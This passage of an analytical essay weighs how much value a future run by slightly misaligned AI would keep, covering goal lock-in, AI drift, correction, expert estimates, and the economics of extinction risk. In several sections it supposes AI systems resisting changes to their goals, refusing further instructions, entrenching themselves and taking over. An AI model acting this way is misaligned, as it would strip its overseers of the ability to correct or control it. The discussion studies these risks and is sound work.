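The formula also assumes that the values of good and bad periods add up, which is false on some moral views. A million star systems that suffer for 1,000 years contain as much suffering as one star system that suffers for a billion years. On the bounded view with separate aggregation described earlier, that much suffering reduces the value of an otherwise ideal future from 1 to 0.20.

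### Preserving a goal in software

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that advanced AI could make some goals last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They describe in three steps how an institution could use such AI to keep pursuing one set of values.

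1. It stores the values exactly. A written constitution can't answer questions its authors never considered, but a stored mind can. The institution keeps many copies and compares them to repair damage. If each copy of a piece of data independently has a 1% chance of corruption between checks, a majority of three copies goes wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and a majority of eleven about 4 times in 10 billion.
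2. It keeps its AI systems loyal. An AI has to learn in order to act competently, and learning might change its goals. For important decisions, the institution can restart several copies of the original AI, brief each one differently and let them discuss the answer. It can also reset its other systems often and have less experienced copies supervise them.
3. It stays in power. If it starts out militarily and economically dominant, it can run far more loyal AI systems than there are potential rebels. It can also keep everything it needs in many places, so that no local disaster destroys it.

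Finnveden and colleagues consider the first and third steps solid. They are less sure of the second because they can't rule out every source of change. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They claim only that such stability is feasible, and say little about how likely anyone is to bring it about.

They also assume that somebody can align the AI with the goal to be preserved, and they don't discuss stable institutions after an AI takeover. But an AI with flawed goals could use many of the same methods to preserve those goals. It could copy itself exactly, including the flaw, without first solving the problem of transferring human values to a machine. It would face a similar problem only if it wanted to build a different and more capable successor.

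### Keeping power for longer each time

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that lock-in can happen even when rulers are free to change their values, if they never do so. He looks for events that could easily have gone differently and whose effects last for a good part of civilisation's lifetime and predictably change its expected value.

MacAskill thinks several technologies could produce such events. Rulers who don't age could stay in office indefinitely. He imagines Stalin copying his mind and staffing the Politburo, the police and the army with himself. People could also design their successors' preferences, so a dictatorship might need no surveillance because its citizens would sincerely support it. A religious believer could edit their own mind to make doubt impossible. And once a society has invented nearly everything it ever will, new technology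 no longer disrupts its arrangements.

A regime doesn't need all of this at the start. If it can probably hold power for 10 years, it can use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this lock-in escape velocity. A regime with a 10% chance of falling in its first 10 years, 5% in the next 20, 2.5% in the next 40, and so on, has about an 81% chance of never falling. If its chance of falling stayed at 10% per decade, it would have about 1 chance in 38,000 of lasting 1,000 years.

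In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of an earlier book by MacAskill, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) objects that immortality doesn't make values stable, since firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely and their values often change. He thinks MacAskill's argument depends on one AI rapidly becoming far more capable than everyone else, which he doubts will happen. Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

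These are good reasons to doubt that longer lives alone would preserve a regime. They are weaker evidence about a regime run by AI, because no firm or nation has been able to restart its founders to ask what they meant, or replace its whole staff with loyal copies. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, but in *Weak point in “most important century”* he names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case and calls his main discussion of it hand-wavy.

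A flawed AI also might not try to entrench itself. MacAskill says that continued power helps people to promote whatever they value, and he cites a long history of purges. The corresponding claim about AI, that agents with almost any goal will seek power, is a version of instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) concludes that none of the leading defences of this claim supports a version strong enough to show that AI would disempower humanity. If he is right, anyone who expects a flawed AI to lock in its goals needs evidence about how developers train it. Even if the AI didn't seek power, a flaw could last if human rulers used the AI to enforce their own mistakes.

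Two more general arguments support expecting some form of lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if a society has any fixed chance per year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly end up in one eventually. Even a chance of 0.1% per century leaves less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of avoiding it for a million years. A reader commenting on MacAskill's forum post *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* argues that values and institutions change largely because technology, the economy and the population change, so they should change much more slowly once rapid growth is over.

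Neither argument establishes whether the lasting values will be good. MacAskill estimates that what happens this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty, measured as variance, about how valuable the future will be, and that extinction and AI takeover account for less than half of that third. He also points out that people who think the effects of every attempt to improve the future will eventually fade can't consistently regard AI takeover as a long-run disaster, because takeover is a lasting loss only if the AI's civilisation stays worse than a human one would have been.

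### Early claims on space

Space settlement could make a temporary flaw permanent. MacAskill estimates that sending small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and every other accessible galaxy would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. An AI that kept a flawed goal for 1,000 years would therefore have plenty of time to launch them all.

Whether these launches would settle who owns the galaxies depends largely on whether star systems are easier to defend than to conquer. If they are, a finders-keepers rule would let the groups that are most powerful when settlement begins keep their power indefinitely, and an auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. Owners might trade later, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one.

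Distance makes mistakes harder to undo. According to Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe*, if an aggressor conquers an occupied galaxy, civilisations in neighbouring galaxies might not learn of it for millions of years, and each may prefer to leave the response to another. A flawed settlement would be just as hard to police from far away.

A launch isn't necessarily irreversible, though. In MacAskill's description, the spacecraft carry an AI and robots that build up industry at their destination, including radio telescopes to receive further instructions. If the AI on board obeys those instructions, people who correct the flaw 1,000 years after launch can transmit the correction, which would arrive at most about 1,000 years after the spacecraft, however far away the galaxy is. If the AI has a fixed goal and good defences, the correction has no effect. In the formula above, a depends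 on how many of the launched spacecraft carry AI that no longer accepts instructions.

Hanson doesn't think any ruler could dominate for ever, because he expects a civilisation from Earth to face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. But a flaw that lasted a billion years would still destroy an enormous amount of value, and the aliens might not be any better. One of Christiano's readers argued that an AI could be worse than extinction if it kept aliens out. MacAskill thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe if all life on Earth died out.

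### AI that accepts correction

An AI with a fixed goal has a reason to resist changes to that goal, because a version of itself with a different goal would do less to achieve the current one. How well the AI can correct itself depends on the kind of goal its developers gave it.

Developers might try to give the AI a copy of human values. If the copy slightly overrates comfort, the AI will value comfort too highly and have no reason to regard this as a mistake. Developers might instead give the AI the aim of doing what a particular group of people would want after long deliberation. This AI could also overrate comfort, but only by wrongly predicting what those people would want. They would want it to correct such predictions, so it has a reason to look for them. If it picked up a small extra motive, its other goals would give it a reason to remove that motive before it grew.

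This protection fails if the AI stops caring what those people want, or if it misunderstands deliberation. It would also help little if the people no longer wanted to correct anything. For example, citizens designed to approve of their society might never ask their perfectly obedient AI to change it.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could be stable against everything except a few accepted sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. MacAskill similarly favours a long period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what is good before it settles distant stars. He accepts that this means locking in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. Hanson replies that any authority strong enough to protect the debate could also take over, and that MacAskill doesn't consider this risk.

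I find no good answer to Hanson in MacAskill's general proposal.

A workable version would have to specify who could remove that authority, and how, once it controlled the AI systems that enforced its decisions.

### Whether reflection leads to the same values

An AI might also correct its own goals by reflecting on them. Carlsmith separates two claims: that agents who start with slightly different values will still differ after long reflection, and that values are fragile, meaning that an AI whose settled values differ slightly from people's will create a future people would rate poorly. Slight differences at the start ruin the future only if both claims are true. If the first is false, the AI will reach the same values as people. If only the first is true, the AI keeps somewhat different values, but people would still rate the future it creates highly. Even if reflection does lead to the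 same values, the AI has to finish reflecting before it commits the galaxies' resources, and then act on its conclusions.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that, even under fairly good conditions, most people with power would come to hold the right moral view and be motivated to act on it.

People already agree about a lot, but often about things like health and wealth, which are useful for almost any goal. That agreement may not last once their options become extreme. Some agreement also comes from social pressure. For example, most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, which their church gave up in 1890 under pressure from the US government. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views could end up much further apart after they do more.

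Past moral progress isn't much more reassuring. Modern people got their values from history, so they would probably see history as progress whichever way it had gone. Many groups won better treatment by protesting, but chickens can't protest, and developers could design digital minds that never complained.

Advanced AI could correct factual mistakes and simulate millions of years of reflection for each person, but people might not want to follow the results. For example, someone might buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspect that, after countless years of ethical thought, they would spend the money on strangers instead.

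The prospects for convergence depend partly on whether moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks, as moral realists claim. If they do, reflection could lead very different minds to the same moral beliefs, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the truth to seem strange, even alien, to most people. People and AI systems could also know what is right without being motivated to do it, unless moral beliefs motivate automatically. In that case, people may avoid learning truths that would make them act against their own interests.

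Anti-realists deny that such facts exist. On one anti-realist view, it is good for you to promote whatever you would prefer after reflecting in the way you choose. Even classical utilitarians could then disagree about which experiences are best, as in Carlsmith's example. People could also disagree about how to reflect, including how much weight to give intuitions compared with simple theories. MacAskill and Moorhouse think shared human preferences are far too weak to lead everyone to the same answers to all these questions.

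The comparison with walkers assumes that nothing draws them towards the same destination, which is the point in dispute. Only fussy moral views require agreement this precise. On an easygoing view, two utilitarians with different theories of pleasure could each be happy with the future the other would choose.

MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish three possibilities, and the value lost to misalignment differs greatly between them. The values and probabilities in this table are invented.

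| What happens under good conditions | Probability | Human-run future | Flawed AI's future | Loss from misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody converges | 40% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Humans converge with each other but not with AI | 20% | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Many humans and AI systems converge | 40% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The expected loss is about 0.12, and 80% of it comes from the case where only humans converge. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this case less plausible than people usually assume. They think that if a good future is a very narrow target, different humans could converge on it only because of something about the world itself, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view, and this might lead AI systems to it too. If they are right, people who expect a huge loss from misalignment in particular are relying on the least likely of the three cases. But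 AI systems that could converge in principle might never reflect, or might not care about the result, and the loss in the last row would then be much larger.

Reflection could also make an initially well-aligned AI worse by human standards. Evolutionary debunking arguments hold that people have reason to doubt their moral beliefs if evolution explains why they have them. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, point out that these arguments recommend drastic revisions to human values, and that an AI might become misaligned in response to them. If moral realism is true and the arguments are sound, the AI might be correcting a human error. Otherwise, it could abandon good values by mistake. A cautious institution could forbid its AI systems to study such arguments, but it would then lose a chance to discover that its own values were wrong.

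### Gradual drift

AI systems could also become less aligned over time without deceiving anyone. Suppose AI's share of economic output rises from 10% to nearly 100% within ten years. People stop working. They keep their official positions, but AI systems make almost every decision. At first the systems are only slightly misaligned and willingly serve people. Their values then change a little with each new generation, through competition or their influence on one another, until they no longer see a reason to obey.

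People have never managed to stop their own values from drifting. Preventing it would often mean controlling what adults say and think, no individual can do much about it, and each small change tends to look harmless. AI systems are easier to monitor, copy and reset than people, and as long as they aim to stay aligned, they have a reason to watch for changes in themselves. The danger of drift is greatest under intense competition, where a developer that skips expensive checks gains an advantage while everyone shares the risk.

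Drift in an AI's values destroys value faster when it has a consistent direction. In the earlier example with a curved limit on resources, the fraction of value an AI kept was the cosine of the angle between its weights and the true ones. In a version with many attributes, if each new generation of AI turns those weights by 1° in a random direction, the AI keeps on average 98% of the value after 100 generations and 22% after 10,000. If competition pushes every turn in the same direction, the AI keeps none of the value after 90 generations.

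Goal drift also limits how much the original flaw matters. If drift erased every starting goal within a million years, the long-run future would be much the same whether today's AI was slightly misaligned or perfectly aligned. Comparing each new generation with a stored original would prevent drift, but it would also preserve any flaw in the original, such as overrating comfort.

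## Numerical estimates, and choosing between a flawed future and a gamble

Several people have estimated how much a future under flawed AI would be worth. These estimates are guesses based on different baselines and moral views, so two people can give the same figure and disagree about nearly all the assumptions behind it.

### Personal estimates

Two of the estimates come from a December 2023 forum discussion between Ryan Greenblatt and Matthew Barnett, *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* Greenblatt thought that AI systems that seized power might achieve 10% to 30% of the value that people in control would. He would be happier to hand the universe to aliens, who he thought might achieve 50% to 90%, partly because an AI takeover would be strong evidence that developers had failed to give the AI the goals they wanted. Barnett found it bizarre to trust aliens more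 than systems that learn from human data.

Barnett then ranked four outcomes by his own values:

| | AI built now | AI built in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 100% | 50% |
| Unaligned | 15% | 25% |

He said he hadn't thought much about the exact numbers. Aligned AI loses half its value over the century because he cares about the people who exist now, their communities and relationships, and something like present values, much of which will disappear in 100 years. He also values conscious beings with good experiences, whenever they live. He didn't explain why unaligned AI scores higher if it comes later. One reason that would fit his values is that nearly everyone alive today will have died by then, so the AI couldn't harm them.

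Shortly before Barnett gave these numbers, Greenblatt had suggested that they might have only minor quantitative disagreements. Barnett's 15% does fall within Greenblatt's range, but they are thinking of different losses. Greenblatt cares mostly about how well someone uses the resources of space, while a large part of Barnett's loss falls on people alive today. When Barnett assumed total utilitarianism in his 2024 essay, he thought alignment might be roughly neutral, which would mean unaligned AI achieves near 100% of the value of aligned AI.

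| Who | Value of the unaligned future | Compared with | Moral view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Almost nothing | A future that inherits human morals in detail | His own, which welcomes very strange minds |
| Greenblatt | 10% to 30% if AI seizes power | A future under human control | Mainly concerned with how well resources are used |
| Barnett | 15% now, 25% in 100 years | Aligned AI now | Gives extra weight to people alive today |
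| Barnett | Roughly 100% | Aligned AI | Total utilitarianism |
| Christiano | About 25% | Aligned AI | His own, open to AI flourishing on its own terms |
| MacAskill | Roughly 0 for AI takeover | The best feasible future | No single theory |

An older estimate by Christiano doesn't fit in this table because it combines the chance of failure with the size of the loss. According to *AN 80*, an issue of a newsletter on alignment research, he thought AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by roughly 10%, and that a concerted effort could bring this down to 5%. A 10% expected loss implies a 10% chance of failure if failure destroys all the value, or about 13% if a quarter of the value survives.

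The percentages also need converting to the scale from 0 to 1. Greenblatt's range becomes 0.02 to 0.06 if a human-run future is worth 0.20, and 0.01 to 0.03 if it is worth 0.10.

These guesses are close to each other, but that is weak evidence that they are right. Greenblatt had spent about one day on the question, and he thought the people he would consider deferring to had probably spent less than three working years on it in total. He also recommended Christiano's essay as the best treatment of the subject, so their estimates aren't independent.

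### Whether delay pays

Barnett's ranking can be used to work out when it is worth waiting a century for safer AI. Let p be the chance that AI built now is aligned, and q the chance that AI built in 100 years is. The expected values are

now: p + 0.15(1 − p)

in 100 years: 0.50q + 0.25(1 − q).

Waiting a century would give only 0.50 even if it made alignment certain. Building now gives more than 0.50 once p exceeds 41%, so above that point no improvement in safety could justify the delay.

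| Chance of alignment now | Expected value of building now | Chance of alignment needed after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.235 | Any, even 0% |
| 20% | 0.32 | Above 28% |
| 30% | 0.405 | Above 62% |
| 40% | 0.49 | Above 96% |
| 50% | 0.575 | No chance is high enough |

When p is below about 12%, delay is better even if AI built later is certain to be unaligned. This is because Barnett scores unaligned AI in 100 years higher than unaligned AI built sooner, the part of his ranking he left unexplained.

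Another participant asked what caused the huge drop from 100% to 50%, since a simple utility calculation would keep aligned AI very close to 100%. On that view, a century is a tiny part of a future that could last billions of years. Suppose aligned AI is worth 1 and unaligned AI 0.15, whether it arrives now or after a century's delay, and there is a 10% chance that some other disaster ends civilisation during the delay. If the chance of alignment now is 20%, waiting is better if it raises that chance above about 24%. Without the risk of another disaster, any increase would be enough.

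Most proposed delays are also much shorter than a century. If the values in Barnett's ranking change evenly over the 100 years, a one-year delay lowers the value of aligned AI by 0.005 and raises the value of unaligned AI by 0.001. With a 50% chance of alignment now, the delay is worth it if it raises that chance by about a quarter of a percentage point. So someone who accepts the whole ranking can reject a century's delay and still favour a one-year delay, if they expect it to raise the chance of alignment by at least that much.

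Greenblatt's rule for people who care mainly about the long run is to keep delaying AI until another year of delay would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by no more than it adds in other risks, such as a nuclear war after which people build AI less safely. He guessed that this point comes when another year removes between 0.01 and 0.1 percentage points of AI risk. The remaining AI risk could then be more than ten times that yearly reduction, because some of it may be very slow to remove.

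He also considered a view that counts only people, gives no weight to creating new ones, and has sharply diminishing returns to wealth and to lifespans beyond 500 years. For that view, he guessed a threshold of about 1 percentage point a year. Barnett thought Greenblatt's threshold for the long-run view was reasonable but would still set it higher.

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) justifies building AI faster largely by the benefits he expects for billions of people alive today, such as better medicine and greater prosperity. He observes that outside debates about AI, almost nobody asks how a decision will affect the next few billion years. He is right about how people usually decide, but few ordinary decisions could determine who controls the galaxies, so his observation doesn't settle whether people should ignore the long run when deciding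 about AI.

The value of a delay also depends on when it happens. In the discussion thread on *Better Futures*, one participant thought a pause might be about ten times as useful once AI can help solve the problems the pause is meant to address. Another replied that an early pause could make a later one more likely by setting a precedent and building the institutions for it. The second participant also worried that AI will be much better at mathematics and programming than at philosophy, where there is little quick feedback to train on. AI might then never help with the questions that matter most to the long-run future, or it might offer persuasive but bad arguments about them.

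### When to accept the flawed future

Suppose people can have a flawed future for certain or take a gamble on the best feasible one, with extinction if they lose. By the definition of the scale, the gamble is worth its probability of success, p. A certain future worth v is therefore better when

v > p.

If the flawed AI's future is worth 0.05, people should prefer any gamble with more than a 5% chance of the best feasible future. That sounds reckless partly because the prize is so unrealistic. Someone who rejects a flawed AI and tries again will more likely get an ordinary human-run future, and the failures may not all be worth zero. If success is worth G and failure is worth u, the gamble is better when

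p > (v − u)/(G − u).

This assumes that v lies between u and G. The table keeps the flawed future at 0.05.

| Value of success | Value of failure | Chance of success that justifies the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Above 5% |
| 0.20 | 0 | Above 25% |
| 0.20 | 0.03 | Above 12% |
| 0.20 | −0.10 | Above 50% |
| 0.20 | −1 | Above 88% |

The gamble is more attractive if failure would still keep some value, and less attractive if failure would cause suffering. MacAskill estimates in draft work that, after allowing for moral uncertainty, bad things like suffering should get roughly 4 to 10 times as much weight as good things. A failure worth −0.02 without this extra weight would be worth between −0.08 and −0.20 with it. For the gamble to be the better choice, its chance of success would then have to exceed 46% with a weight of 4, or 63% with a weight of 10.

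The moral view changes v even more. On a linear view, nearly any gamble on the best feasible future beats a common-sense utopia around one star. On a bounded view that scores this utopia at 0.8, the gamble is better only if its chance of success exceeds 80%. Forethought reports its authors' intuition that no future could justify a 99.9% risk of painless extinction when common-sense utopia is available for certain. But that intuition implies only that the utopia scores above 0.001, so the utopia could still lack almost all the value of the best feasible future.

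The choice also depends on whether the flawed future is permanent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people later correct the AI before it has committed many resources, and that correction raises the future's value to 0.20. The flawed option is then worth 0.125 instead of 0.05. A gamble between 0.20 and extinction is now better only if its chance of success exceeds about 63%, compared with 25% if correction is impossible. Extinction can't be corrected, so the prospect of correction is a strong reason to accept a flawed AI, but only if the AI still takes instructions.

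A future can score low and still be wonderful, like the world worth only 10⁻⁵ in Moorhouse's example. Under the rule above, someone should give up that world for a 1-in-10,000 chance of the best feasible future. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to doubt that 10⁻⁵ was the right score, or that people should always maximise expected value when the alternative is already wonderful.

In the discussion thread, a reader raised a related worry, asking Moorhouse why people should aim for a narrow target if they will probably miss it and could reliably make ordinary futures better instead. Moorhouse agreed that the strategy with the best chance of a great future could have a lower expected value than others. For example, people might concentrate power massively and hope that whoever holds it decides well. If this gave a 5% chance of a future worth 1 and otherwise a future worth 0.02, its expected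 value would be 0.069, which is less than the value of a certain future worth 0.10.

Moorhouse added that even the plan with the highest expected value might not be the right one. He hopes the two aims lead to similar actions in practice, since concentrated power looks bad for both. The reader replied with the philosopher Gerald Gaus's point that the nearest improvement sometimes lies in the opposite direction from the best possible society, in which case people would have to choose between the two aims.

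### Bostrom's rule

Bostrom proposed a simpler rule, which he calls maxipok, that doesn't require scoring flawed futures. Under this rule, people trying to do impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. In *Astronomical Waste*, he argued that for a risk-neutral total utilitarian, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

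Maxipok is awkward for flawed AI because it classes every outcome as either OK or a catastrophe. If a future worth 0.05 counts as OK, the rule gives people no reason to prefer one worth 0.20, and if it counts as a catastrophe, no reason to prefer it to extinction. The rule can also recommend a much worse gamble. Suppose one policy has a 90% chance of a future worth 0.10 and another has an 80% chance of a future worth 0.50, with extinction otherwise. If both futures count as OK, maxipok recommends the first policy, even though its expected value is 0.09 and the second's is 0.40.

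Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb. He wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful when they vary continuously. Forethought calls the assumption of a sharp divide Dichotomy and considers three arguments for it.

One argument is that decent civilisations improve until they are nearly ideal, so a society good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve 90%. Forethought replies that an immortal dictator might never improve, for the same reasons that people might not converge on the right moral view. Much the same would be true of an AI with a fixed and slightly flawed goal.

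Another argument is that value has a low ceiling, so nearly every surviving civilisation comes close to it. But as the earlier comparison of bounded views showed, a low ceiling doesn't guarantee this if bad things count separately from good ones.

The best use of resources might also be so much better than almost every other use that a future without it would be worth close to nothing. Forethought replies that groups with different values may divide the resources, in which case the future's value could fall anywhere between close to nothing and the best possible.

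Uncertainty also tends to produce expected values between the two extremes. Someone might be sure that a particular future is either superb or worthless but not know which. If they give each possibility a 50% chance, the future's expected value is about half the maximum, and a policy that changes what kind of future people get can be worth as much as one that prevents extinction.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the same argument, defends something close to the rule. The commenter thinks most events that would permanently move civilisation away from the best outcomes would leave it with less than 10% of the value it would otherwise have had. These events would therefore count as existential catastrophes, and following maxipok would already mean trying to prevent them. The commenter accepts some exceptions, such as a universe split equally between a civilisation that uses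 it well and one that doesn't.

This is a good defence against the charge that maxipok neglects everything except extinction, but it doesn't help people compare catastrophes. If one AI keeps 9% of the value and another keeps 0.1%, both count as failures, although the first outcome is 90 times as good. Developers who can't rule out failure need a way to choose between failures.

### Multiplying survival by flourishing

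MacAskill replaces the single probability with two numbers. Surviving is the chance of avoiding a future worth roughly nothing, and flourishing is the expected value of the future if people avoid one. The expected value of the future is their product. With his figures of 80% and 10%, it is

0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

With an 80% chance of survival and flourishing at 10%, the expected value is 0.08. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 0.10. With survival still at 80%, increasing flourishing to just 12.5% would have the same effect, and increasing it to 50% would raise the expected value to 0.40. Increasing flourishing to 100% would gain 36 times as much as guaranteeing survival. This ratio is 361 if survival starts at 95% and flourishing at 5%, and 9,801 if they start at 99% and 1%.

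MacAskill adds that a world that barely avoids extinction is more likely to be badly coordinated and vulnerable, so its future may be worth less than average. This makes preventing extinction less valuable than the simple product. He also thinks flourishing gets less attention, because most people want to avoid disaster for their own sake but would be content with a future far below the best.

The ratios measure only the size of the two problems. MacAskill calls doubts about tractability, or how much progress extra effort would bring, the strongest argument against his view. Because of these doubts, he claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority. With survival at 80% and flourishing at 10%, one percentage point of flourishing is worth eight times as much as one percentage point of survival. Work on survival is still better if the same effort would add more than eight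 times as many points to survival as to flourishing.

Percentage points may not be the right way to compare progress. Because the two numbers multiply, increasing either by 10% has the same effect: 0.88 × 0.10 and 0.80 × 0.11 both equal 0.088. If effort changes each number by a similar proportion, flourishing has no advantage at the margin, however far it is from its ceiling. Its advantage depends on large improvements being possible, which nobody has shown.

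The product also treats AI takeover as worth nothing. If S is the chance of avoiding failure, F the value of success and u the value of failure, the expected value becomes

S × F + (1 − S) × u.

If S stays at 0.8, F stays at 0.1, and every failure is a takeover by a flawed AI, then raising u from 0 to 0.05 adds 0.01 to the expected value. Halving the chance of failure while u stays at 0 adds the same amount. People could therefore work on making failure less bad, as well as on preventing it and on improving success. Greenblatt said he might come to think that giving AI systems somewhat more sensible values achieves more than trying to prevent takeover, but he wasn't yet persuaded. He preferred to work on takeover partly because he deferred to others.

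How far u can rise depends on what causes the takeover. Developers may be able to influence what an AI cares about even if they can't make it obedient. But if the training that makes an AI disobedient also worsens its other values, as experiments on emergent misalignment suggest it might, disobedience and bad values will be hard to separate.

### Discounting and aversion to risk

Economists, by contrast, usually evaluate the same gamble by counting the welfare people get from consumption, giving less weight to later welfare, and assuming that each increase in consumption adds less welfare than the one before. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in return for the growth that very capable AI might bring. "P(doom)" is popular shorthand for someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.

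In their model, consumption C produces welfare at a rate of

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ).

θ measures aversion to risk. When θ is 1, the formula becomes log C, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. When θ is above 1, welfare has a ceiling. Consumption of 1 is the minimum needed to survive, and welfare at that level is zero, the same as after death.

If AI doesn't take control, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. If an aligned AI takes control, growth might reach 30%, but if the AI is misaligned everyone dies at once. Let W₀ be total discounted welfare without AI control and W₁ total discounted welfare with an aligned AI in control. The planner accepts a chance of misalignment m if (1 − m)W₁ is greater than W₀, so the largest acceptable chance is

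m = 1 − W₀/W₁.

This is the earlier choice rule in another form. The safe future has the value v = W₀/W₁ on a scale where extinction is 0 and the aligned AI's future is 1. With a discount rate of 3% a year, Growiec and Prettner get these results.

| Aversion to risk, θ | Value of the safe future | Largest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 (aligned AI gives infinite welfare) | Anything below 100% |
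| 1 | 0.55 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.997 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.99999 | 0.001% |

One sentence in the paper gives 0.0028% instead of the 0.28% in the table here, but the paper's own table and the formula support 0.28%. The paper favors values of θ above 1, which fit most measurements of how individuals treat risk, and concludes that the world invests far too little in AI safety.

The sharp change between θ = 1 and θ = 1.5 depends on how close people already are to the highest possible welfare. The published thresholds are consistent with present consumption of about 47,000 times the survival minimum. At θ = 1.5, people at that level already have more than 99% of the highest possible welfare, so growth can add very little. If present consumption were 100 times the minimum, which seems more plausible, the planner would still be cautious under the same formula, but would accept a risk of up to about 6% instead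 of 0.28%.

The model has no partly good futures under misaligned AI. An AI that pursues too narrow a version of human consumption eventually stops supplying something people need, such as fresh water, and they die. If a misaligned AI instead produced a fraction u of the welfare that an aligned AI would, the largest acceptable risk would become (1 − v)/(1 − u). With θ = 1 and u = 0.25, that risk would rise from 45% to 60%.

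Suppose a misaligned AI kept everyone alive forever at today's standard of living and took the rest of the universe for itself. With θ = 1, this future would be worth about 52% as much as the future with an aligned AI. With θ = 1.5 and the paper's starting consumption, it would be worth 99.6% as much. On a linear view that counts what happens in other galaxies, the same future would be an almost total loss. So a planner who is extremely averse to extinction can still be nearly indifferent to losing the rest of the universe.

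Discounting has a similar effect. At 3% a year, about 95% of the weight in the calculation falls within the first century. With θ = 1, the planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 42 years after the AI took control, because those years of rapid growth would outweigh everything afterwards. With θ = 1.5, the delay would have to be about 196 years. Such calculations address sensible questions about the interests of people alive now, but their results hardly depend on whether civilisation lasts a thousand years or a billion.

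Barnett thinks there is a case for high discount rates because nobody can predict the distant future. Greenblatt would apply a single discount for this uncertainty instead of an annual one. He thinks he has at least a small influence on whether a civilisation that humans broadly endorse exists in a million years. Uncertainty might therefore reduce the long-run stakes to 10% or 1% of their apparent size, but not to 10⁻³⁰ of it. A discount of 1% a year reduces anything a million years away to practically nothing, including the torture of any number of people. If Greenblatt is right, long-run outcomes still matter most to anyone who counts future lives equally.

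Growiec and Prettner warn that their welfare formula uses people's attitudes to changes in their own consumption to represent humanity's attitude to extinction, and that economists have barely explored whether this is justified. They also think a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably make the choice, rather than a benevolent planner, and that the public records of such people suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk. Competition may also push these leaders to gamble. People who prefer a modest but safe future may therefore have no say in whether to risk it.
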